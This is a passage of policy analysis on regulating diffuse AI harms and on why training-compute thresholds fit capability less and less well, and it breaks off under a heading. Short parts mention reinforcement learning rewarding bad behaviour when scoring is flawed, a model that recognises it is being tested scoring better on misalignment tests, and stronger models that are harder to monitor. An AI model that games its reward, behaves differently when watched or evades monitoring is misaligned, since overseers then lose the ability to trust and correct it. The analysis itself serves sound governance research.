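Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that it would be oversensitive and make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who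 was reportedly considering cutting the project.

The Uber case shows that the law can deal with a harm that has structural causes. Uber was easy to identify, and a rule against testing cars on public roads without a working emergency brake would have applied regardless of the engineers' motives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that legislatures, agencies and courts often correct structural pressures within a country, and that the biggest obstacle is usually regulators' lack of resources and competence. They are more pessimistic about rivalry between countries, because no authority governs the competitors.

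### What a regulatory duty needs

Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what a collective norm requires: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor them, and political means to punish violations. An ordinary regulatory duty has similar requirements:

- an addressee
- a trigger that officials can observe
- a standard of conduct clear enough for the addressee to know whether it is complying
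- a link between breaches and harm, so that better compliance means less harm

A speed limit has all four. It binds drivers, applies when they use a particular road, sets a maximum speed, and is based on good evidence that faster crashes kill more people.

For regulation, the link between an act and a harm does not have to hold in every case. Police can fine a speeding driver who has hit nobody, whereas a court awarding damages normally has to trace a particular injury to a particular act. A harm too diffuse for a lawsuit may therefore still be suitable for regulation.

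### A weapon and a loss of trust

For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the addressee is the developer. The trigger can be training above a compute threshold, or a worrying result in a dangerous-capability evaluation. The standard can require the developer to test the model, block dangerous requests and protect the weights. The link is that attackers who can't get the model's help are less likely to succeed.

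Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, dispute that link. They point out that information about creating pathogens is already on the internet. The hard parts are getting raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions an attacker would ask are ordinary biology questions, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. They make the same argument about phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into opening a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary deadline reminder, and the malicious part is a web page that the model has no access to.

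This objection works well against a duty to make misuse impossible, but less well against a duty to test, secure and monitor models. Narayanan and Kapoor see value in monitoring, since hundreds of requests from one account reveal more than a single request. Their claim that information is not the main obstacle also depends on what models can do, because a model that could guide a novice through the laboratory work would remove part of the difficulty. O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. A law on weapons therefore has an addressee, a trigger and a standard available, and the dispute is over how much the model adds to the danger.

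Trust in public information is a much harder case. Imagine that over five years a marketing firm uses a chatbot to write thousands of product reviews, a website publishes 500 automated articles a day, campaign volunteers produce slanted summaries of real news, and teenagers share fake celebrity videos as jokes. They all use different tools. By the end, people have less trust in reviews, news and recordings, including honest ones.

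A law could bind the users, the toolmakers or the websites, but there are thousands of them and each contributes very little. It would also have no obvious trigger, because trust declines over years without any event an official could point to. Setting a standard of conduct is even harder. A law can forbid some false statements, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading content did 50 times more than false content to increase vaccine hesitancy. A duty not to mislead people with true facts would cover much journalism and most political campaigning.

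The link between breach and harm is also weak. If a thousand tools contributed equally, perfect behavior by one toolmaker would remove only a tenth of a percent of the material, too little for readers to notice. Some of the harm doesn't require a fake. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions the "liar's dividend", the benefit public figures get from dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated.

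Part of this failure comes from looking at one company at a time. A rule requiring all thousand toolmakers to label their output would affect nearly all the material. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act included a duty to disclose deepfakes, so lawmakers knew how to regulate part of this harm before ChatGPT existed. They had no acceptable standard for accurate but slanted text, and no measure of trust that could show whether a rule was working.

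### When one company's restraint changes little

Competition can also mean that one company's conduct has little effect on the danger. Suppose three companies each have a similar model ready in January, and one spends six more months testing. If the other two release theirs immediately, the public faces much the same danger, and the careful company loses half a year's sales. Companies that buy AI face similar pressure. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that keep strict human oversight of their decisions to lose out to firms that hand more control to AI.

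A national law can remove much of this problem by binding all three developers at once. They are easy to find, officials can observe a release, and the law can set a minimum amount of testing. Rules for frontier models do some of this when they require every covered developer to test. But a minimum only limits how far companies can cut back on testing. The three would still race to build the most capable model, and tests of any one model could not show whether the industry as a whole was moving too fast.

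No legislature can bind rival countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would choose autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals can sometimes cooperate. Governments could monitor missile sites and chemical production. An agreement on AI would need to cover something as easy to monitor, which is an argument for controlling chips or training compute.

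### The Digital Services Act

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, EU lawmakers adopted a tool for some diffuse harms, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. Other fields had been dealing with combined effects for much longer.

| Law | Addressee | What it measures | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | User numbers; the service's effects on rights, elections, health and other interests | Assess these risks every year and reduce them |
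| Bank rules aimed at the whole financial system | The largest banks, and sometimes all banks | Banks' size and connections; growth of credit | Hold more capital |
| Cumulative-impact review in US environmental law | Federal agencies | A project's effects combined with those of other projects | Study the effects before approving the project |

The Digital Services Act requires the largest services to look for systemic risks in their design, functioning and use at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, and independent auditors check these measures. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

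Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, observes that the Act mostly concerns "ongoing, diffuse and often indirect impacts", not specific events that might or might not happen. Because no single person is responsible for these harms, the Act places duties on the platform where many people's posts come together. It applies based on a platform's number of users, which is about as easy to count as training compute. But the standard is vague, because the Act requires platforms to reduce negative effects on "civic discourse" without defining the term. Griffin warns that the companies will have great power to decide what counts as a risk.

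Nineteen services published the first assessments and audits in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center, found that these largely neglected the role of platform design and were vague about data and methods. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) examined the next round from Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X. It found that the companies still blamed "bad actors" more than their own recommendation systems, and listed many countermeasures without giving baseline figures or measured results. ECNL (2026), a legal nonprofit, found that later reports were better structured but still not specific enough about fundamental rights.

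Romania's presidential election of November 2024 was an early test. The constitutional court annulled the results after civil society groups accused TikTok of amplifying one candidate's content and the intelligence services alleged cyberattacks and influence operations. The Commission then opened proceedings against TikTok. According to the digital rights group EFF, TikTok's own risk assessment spent eight pages on elections and civic discourse. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, which also covers elections in Germany and Poland, calls the record "sobering". Several of these critics campaign for stronger regulation. The reviews of risk assessments also relied on published reports, which are less reliable evidence of what companies did than of what they disclosed.

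A recent case suggests that the Act may have more force than those reports imply. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to properly assess or reduce the risk of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, December 3, 2026). Some of the ads used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. Millions of scam ads had produced billions of impressions in the EU, and the risk had stayed largely unchanged through four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest the findings.

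The Commission could act against Meta without tracing the individual scammers, as a law on diffuse harm should allow. But fraud is much easier to define and count than damage to civic discourse, and the Commission still took more than two and a half years to go from opening proceedings to preliminary findings.

The Digital Services Act will soon cover an AI product as well. The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT would count as a very large search engine, with the extra duties starting by January 2027. The decision concerns ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. It is unclear whether the duties extend to chats that involve no web search. Vermeulen and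 Lemoine argue that OpenAI should assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects news publishers, because the Digital Services Act protects media pluralism. Such an assessment would cover part of a harm that the AI Act's model rules miss, in which several chatbots together drive local news sites out of business.

To deal with more of AI's diffuse harms, the EU would have to cover chat as well as search, and to specify what companies must measure. Someone would also have to add up the effects of different services, since each company assesses only its own services. Even then, the Act would not cover people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

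### Banks and rivers

Bank supervisors have a more developed way of dealing with harms that no single firm causes. After the 2008 financial crisis, they began scoring the world's largest banks on their size, complexity, cross-border business, connections to other institutions, and how hard they would be to replace. A bank with a high score must hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The amount depends on how much damage the bank's failure could do to others, and supervisors don't have to prove that the bank has already caused any.

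Bank supervisors can also respond to the state of the whole financial system. Under the countercyclical capital buffer, a national authority compares the ratio of credit to national output with its long-term trend. If lending is growing dangerously fast, the authority can require every bank to hold more capital, normally up to 2.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, even if each bank's own loans look sound. A similar approach to a harm like the loss of public trust would not require showing that any one company's behavior made a difference.

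It is hard to tell how well these rules have worked. The largest banks had much more capital in 2020 than in 2008 and survived the pandemic, but governments and central banks also gave the economy enormous support. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $209 billion in assets, below the $250 billion at which stricter federal standards apply automatically. Officials still judged that its failure endangered the financial system, and they guaranteed all its deposits. Compute thresholds can miss dangerous AI models in the same way.

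In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) presents an "accumulative" hypothesis, that many smaller harms from AI could weaken society until a shock causes irreversible collapse. In her main scenario, years of manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights leave countries divided and fragile. A cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments are too mistrusted and too busy at home to respond together. Since the damage would build up in many sectors, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, "like financial regulators tracking systemic risk".

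These bodies would need to know what to measure and at what level to act. Bank supervisors have decades of data on lending and losses, all expressed in money. Kasirzadeh argues that monitoring could eventually identify critical thresholds for AI, but she does not try to set them. Bank capital also makes a failure less harmful whatever its cause, and AI regulators would have no equivalent.

Environmental law has a procedure for adding up small effects before they become serious. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations from 1978 required agencies to include the effects of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever was responsible for them. A mine that takes a little water from a river may do no harm alone, but it could do harm if nine other mines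 already take the same amount.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes agencies study harm but does not require them to prevent it, as the Supreme Court held in 1989. Critics also blame it for long delays. Its coverage of combined effects shrank in 2025, when the White House's environmental council withdrew its NEPA regulations, including the provision on cumulative effects, and the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects.

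An AI version of NEPA would need a government decision to apply to. Without licensing, no agency approves the release of a model, but agencies do decide what software they buy. Before an agency bought an AI tool to process benefit claims, the law could require it to study how many other decisions about the same people already depend on AI.

The Clean Water Act is a stronger precedent. For a polluted river, a state calculates how much of a pollutant the water can take and divides that total among the sources. This has worked better for factories, which need permits for their discharge pipes, than for farms, whose runoff mostly needs no permit. AI companies resemble the factories, and their millions of users resemble the farms. Applying the same method to AI would also require knowing how much misleading text a society can take, which nobody knows.

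### Preparing society instead

Governments can also protect the people and institutions that AI might harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think most defenses against misuse should be at the places where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. But such defenses impose costs on everyone other than the developers. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of these costs, but add that "legally speaking, we have no tool to enforce that". This may be too pessimistic, because a tax on AI revenue would make developers contribute without anyone having to trace a harm to a particular model.

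Bernardi and colleagues call such preparation societal adaptation. It can make harmful use more difficult, limit the initial harm, or repair the damage afterwards. To protect elections, for example, governments could criminalize interference, platforms could detect and label AI-generated content, and a country could rerun a badly compromised vote. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim that each would work. Each measure has an addressee, but it is rarely the model's developer.

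Adaptation becomes more important as models get cheaper to build. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that relied only on controlling developers would have to supervise more and more of them.

Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim, two of the paper's five authors, had supplied many of the arguments for model rules and compute thresholds. They saw adaptation as a complement to those rules. Their view supports a common reply to critics, that model rules are a first step and give governments information they can use against wider harms. Reports on large training runs indicate where new capabilities are likely to appear, and tests before release give society time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they want red-teaming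 to provide early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

The reply is convincing for sudden new capabilities. If tests show that a model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals can fix them before criminals get a similar model. It is less convincing for harms that depend on how widely people use AI. The reports that developers owed under Executive Order 14110 covered training, security and test results. They would not have shown how many employers had replaced staff with AI, or how many voters got their news from a chatbot. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could also require usage statistics, which would provide some of this information.

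On labor and civil rights, the executive order instructed federal agencies to take steps such as studying the effects on jobs and publishing guidance for employers. It could do little more, because a president can direct agencies without Congress but generally needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies.

### Laws against gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a harm that better information might not prevent. Labor receives about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies and governments therefore depend on people as workers, customers and taxpayers, so they have a reason to serve human interests. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less need to keep its citizens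 satisfied.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue progressively. They also propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the share of popular culture that people still create. All these laws could be addressed to companies. But the researchers expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would profit from evading them and countries without such limits might grow faster. Some remedies could also shift the problem elsewhere, since people who lived on state benefits would depend heavily on the state. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" to stop the process.

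Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues show societies sliding toward catastrophe as events reinforce one another, with nothing like a mass political movement pushing back. The objection is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue at length that economic power would help companies weaken political resistance. If Jedlička is right, lawmakers may be able to respond to gradual harms as they appear, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, lawmakers may lose that ability. Both sides rely on theory and historical analogy, so there is little evidence yet to settle the disagreement.

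### Impossible to regulate, or never drafted?

The claim that diffuse harms had no legal tool could mean that no rule was possible or only that nobody had drafted one, and which is true depends on the harm.

| Harm | Possible addressee | Situation in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads that impersonate celebrities | Platforms | EU law already applied to the largest ones |
| Undisclosed deepfakes | Toolmakers and users | The EU's draft AI Act had a disclosure duty |
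| Companies cutting tests to keep up with rivals | All developers in a country | *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed common standards |
| People's loss of economic influence | Employers and AI companies | Taxes and oversight duties were familiar, but no detailed proposal used them for this |
| Arms races between countries | Governments, through a treaty | No authority could enforce a rule |
| A general decline in public trust | Unclear | No agreed measure or standard of conduct |

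Only arms races and the general decline in trust are nearly impossible to regulate, and treaties have sometimes restrained arms races. The main obstacle to regulating people's loss of economic influence was the lack of a proposal.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained structural risk in 2019, but they recommended bringing in social scientists and thinking about new institutions, not a particular law. In July 2023, advocates of model rules offered lawmakers standards, a possible threshold and ways to enforce them. Kasirzadeh's paper appeared in January 2024, Bernardi and colleagues' in May 2024, and Kulveit and colleagues' in January 2025, all after President Biden had issued his executive order and EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. Structural risk probably lacked a similar proposal because it is hard to draft a law against something that nobody can measure.

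The lack of a legal tool also explains American choices better than European ones. The United States had no equivalent of the Digital Services Act, and its constitutional protection of speech would make one difficult to pass. The EU already had that law when it negotiated the AI Act, but negotiators still chose training compute over the number of business users as the automatic trigger for the AI Act's higher tier.

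## 2024 to 2026: training compute becomes a weaker guide to capability

The compute thresholds of 2023 and 2024 were based on the assumption that developers make a model more capable mainly by using more computation to train it. In January 2025, Caputo warned that lawmakers in several jurisdictions were relying on this assumption while leading companies were already turning to other methods. Over the next two years, those methods made it harder to judge a model's abilities from its training compute alone.

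### Computation at the time of use

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model. Before answering, a reasoning model generates a long series of intermediate steps, in which it can try several approaches and correct mistakes. The same trained model can do better on a hard problem by generating more steps, which takes more computation.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The full version of o1, a reasoning model, scored about 143 in December 2024, compared with 129 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main conventional model at the time. Since o1 appeared, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

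Thresholds for training compute rest on the assumption that training determines what a model can do, but developers can replace some of that compute by using more computation per answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer than is normally efficient usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25, might therefore match one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and programming, the reduction can reach a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but this requires 100,000 to a million times the computation per answer.

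That extra computation costs money every time the model is used, which makes the exchange a bad one for a chatbot with millions of users but much better for a hostile government or criminal group that needs only a few good answers. Neither Executive Order 14110 nor the AI Act counted computation at the time of use toward its threshold.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reasoning models also depend on heavier reinforcement learning. The developer has a model attempt tasks, such as math problems with known answers, and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Heim and Koessler had left such later training out of their compute count because it usually used so little. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers then made little progress by scaling up pre-training. OpenAI scaled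 it up by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5 and quietly retired the model. The company built o1, o3 and GPT-5 by applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to pre-trained models.

This weakens the link between a model's loss (its error in predicting text) and its capability, and the thresholds rely on that link. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published losses for many of their models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures below, along with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. The last column has Epoch AI's public scores. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses cannot be compared.

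| Model | Loss after pre-training | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.279 | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

OpenAI's models gained about 20 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pre-training even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The second comparison is less certain because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between those releases.

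The EU's method of counting suits this change better than Heim and Koessler's because it includes reinforcement learning. But even a complete count adds together operations with very different effects, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability if their developers divided the compute differently between the two stages.

### Distillation and DeepSeek

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. Compute thresholds rely on a model's own total covering the computation its abilities depend on, but a distilled model's abilities also depend on the computation used to train the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for distillation reducing the computation needed by up to about tenfold. With a tenfold reduction, a developer could use 5 × 10^24 operations to get the abilities of a model that would otherwise take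 5 × 10^25, and so stay below the EU threshold. Regulators could adjust the count only if they knew that distillation had taken place, which an outsider may be unable to tell from the finished model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far below the thresholds a strong model could be. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

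6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, but the model scored 133 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of GPT-4o. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which scored 140. OpenAI's full o1, released a month earlier, scored only three points higher. DeepSeek later said turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, about 5 percent of the $5.6 million it reported for training V3. It also trained six smaller models on R1's outputs and published their weights.

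Those costs exclude failed experiments and chip purchases, so they don't show that anyone with $6 million could have done the same. But they are evidence against the assumption that only developers above the thresholds could get close to the frontier. DeepSeek did not close the gap permanently. Its V4 Pro scored 149 in April 2026, about the same as GPT-5 eight months earlier.

### Several models in one system

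Regulators apply a compute threshold to one model at a time, but customers increasingly use systems that combine several. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several trained models, and ChatGPT sent each request to either a quick model or a slower reasoning model, depending on how difficult the request was.

Combining models can also produce abilities that none of them has alone. Suppose a small model solves a type of problem in 10 percent of attempts, and a second model can reliably recognize a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, 20 attempts will include at least one success 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^20), without any further training. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes and real checkers make errors. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention enhancing a model by choosing among solutions and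 by "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work in stages. They do not estimate how much training compute these methods save.

Adding up the training compute of every model in a system would not solve this. Ten models trained with 2 × 10^24 operations each would reach a total of 2 × 10^25, even if nine of them were near-copies that added nothing to the system's capability.

### The arithmetic of efficiency

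Better algorithms and data also reduce the training compute needed for a given level of capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it is

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 5 × 10^23 in late 2026. If the true rate were threefold, it would take about 4 × 10^24. The requirement would drop below the EU threshold after 15 months at the faster rate and after 25 months at the slower one. The calculation is partly hypothetical, because nobody had trained a model with 10^26 operations in 2023, and some improvements may work only at certain scales.

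A government that wants to keep covering the same capability therefore has to lower its threshold. But a threshold of 5 × 10^23 operations would also cover Meta's Llama-3 8B, a small model from 2024. A lower threshold catches obsolete models along with efficient new ones, because models trained with the same number of operations differ greatly in ability depending on when and how developers trained them.

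Cheaper computation is a reason to raise the threshold. If the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, a $70 million training run of 10^26 operations will cost $26 million three years later. To keep exempting developers who cannot afford a $70 million run, the threshold would have to rise to 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

Because the two trends compound, a capability that once took a $70 million training run would cost about $120,000 three years later at the sixfold rate, or just under $1 million at the threefold rate. A threshold low enough to keep covering that capability would also cover universities and startups. Lawmakers can avoid choosing between covering the capability and exempting these developers only if they care solely about the newest capabilities and if those still appear first in the largest training runs.

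### Frontier models below 10^26

Evidence against that second condition came from Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had helped establish the link between compute and loss in a 2020 paper on scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic. On December 4, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train.

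McCandlish announced the same finding on social media, adding that many of the models had used considerably less and that people outside the company had tended to overestimate the figures. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, relays McCandlish's clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Anthropic therefore did not reach the lower figure by leaving out the part of training that had grown most.

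Kaplan attributed the result to algorithmic progress and said that even a developer that put no limits on the speed of its research might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had already been asking since June 2026 for the compute threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25 operations.

Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be important exceptions. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training costs, pointed out that they may have used more than 10^26. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that newer methods have since cut the requirement by a factor of three, so a new model of the same quality would need about 10^26. He also guessed that Anthropic's next, larger model would take about 1.5 × 10^27. If so, a threshold of 10^26 would still cover the very best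 models but miss others that had led the field only months earlier.

Such guesses are unreliable. Nesov had previously put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and revised that figure after the disclosure. Anthropic's own expectations may have changed too. According to a blog note by Willison (2025), the company said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Outsiders who can't see the records of the developer or its cloud provider have to infer training compute from chip purchases and prices.

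The same problem affects counts of models. At the end of 2024, when about 20 models had passed 10^25 operations, Pistillo and Villalobos found none in Epoch AI's database known to be above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Kaplan's disclosure makes that projection less reliable, because some of the recent estimates behind such counts may be too high and developers may have less need for larger runs than the trend implied.

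### Measuring loss instead

If compute no longer tracks capability closely, a regulator could measure something nearer to capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the loss that a model reaches in pre-training, expressed as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, meaning that the model was on average about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely ones.

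Loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as greater compute, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It is also less likely than an exam score to reach a ceiling. Pachocki wanted developers to agree not to cross a shared limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behavior. He expected new capabilities of an unknown kind to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

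OpenAI's models may soon reach that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI had an internal model at 0.732 in November 2026. At the recent rate, it would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

Kaplan agreed that loss is valuable for research and forecasting but had three objections to using it as a limit. First, loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored about 10 points lower on the capabilities index, so a limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an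 upper bound".

The second objection is that developers could make their models' losses look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers do not pay for a low loss. They could, for example, change the last part of pre-training or train partly toward a different objective. To lower a score based on the finished model's abilities, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Compute is also harder to manipulate than loss.

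Third, a limit on pre-training might push companies to use smaller models with more intense reinforcement learning, which can reward bad behavior if a task's scoring is flawed. As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models from the same generation in automated tests for misaligned behavior, where a lower score is better. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan called this preliminary, and 机器之心 notes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which could explain its lower score. Stronger pre-trained models can also do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

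The objection about reinforcement learning is the strongest, because it rests on OpenAI's own loss measurements, and Epoch AI's public scores show the same pattern. Differences in how companies split text into tokens would also complicate a legal limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If one company's method produces 30 percent more tokens from the same text, equally good predictions give a loss per token that is 23 percent lower. Regulators could correct for this by measuring every model's loss per character on the same secret text, but each developer would have to let them test its unfinished model.

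Loss also lacks one of the main advantages compute had for lawmakers in 2023, because before training a developer can only predict it. A duty that starts before training would have to depend on that forecast or on another trigger. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add scores for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Regulators would have more information, but there would be no single number a company could check in advance.

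### The developers behind the largest computers

Compute can still be defended as a way to identify who is likely to build the most capable models, even if it is a poor way to rank the models themselves. Caputo notes that thresholds had directed regulators' attention to a few well-resourced companies. Later results support this defense. By Epoch AI's count, 13 models set new records on its index between the release of o1-mini in September 2024 and June 2026. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic.

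Other developers were not far behind. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157, a level the best American models had first passed in March. A rule that covered just the three leaders would therefore give society a few months of warning about a new capability before another company developed a similar one.

Spending more on one training run does not guarantee a leading model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The article suggests that xAI may have lacked the algorithmic improvements its competitors had found by running many experiments.

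Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company can use enormous amounts of compute to discover an efficient method, then train its best model with less than 10^26 operations. A threshold for single models would not cover that model, even though the company's total compute would still mark it as a leading developer. This favors entity-based regulation.

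## 2025 to 2026: laws that bind the developer, and government review of releases

In July 2025, seventeen months before Kaplan's disclosure, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that lawmakers should stop using models to decide whom to regulate. They proposed entity-based regulation, which would cover developers based on features such as their spending and rely less on rules about models and uses.

### What counts as a new model?

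If a law requires a safety report for each new model, someone has to decide when a model is new. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, combine several, or change the software around them. A strict definition would require a report for every minor adjustment, while a loose one would let a company make a model much more dangerous without reporting anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running. Between those reports, it would also have to report any decision likely to increase capability substantially or create a serious risk. These duties would apply whether the company called the result a new model or an update.

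Counting compute raises similar questions. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a law has to settle whether the repeated work counts. If models begin to learn continuously after release, running a popular model could eventually push its total compute over any threshold. A developer could also use a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but that states may answer them differently, so the same model would be covered in one state and not in another.

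They also considered making dangerous properties the trigger, but found that this would reward developers for not testing their models. A developer that never tested whether its models deceive people would never find the evidence that would bring it under the law.

Other dangers, such as sabotage by staff or the theft of a training method, are not features of a model. A company might also use a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, without releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models. One is a skilled autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and the other is a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a safety test on its own, but together they could pose a serious risk.

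As an illustration, they suggest a trigger of spending more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planning to in the current one. They expect the set of frontier companies and those companies' budgets to change more slowly than training methods, and they think legislators without technical training could follow such changes more easily. A high figure would also exempt startups.

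A spending trigger still needs definitions. Accountants would have to decide which salaries and chips count as advanced AI research, and companies could argue for years about the sample text's reference to abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". But under almost any reading, the trigger would cover a company spending many billions on AI.

### Shell companies and small firms

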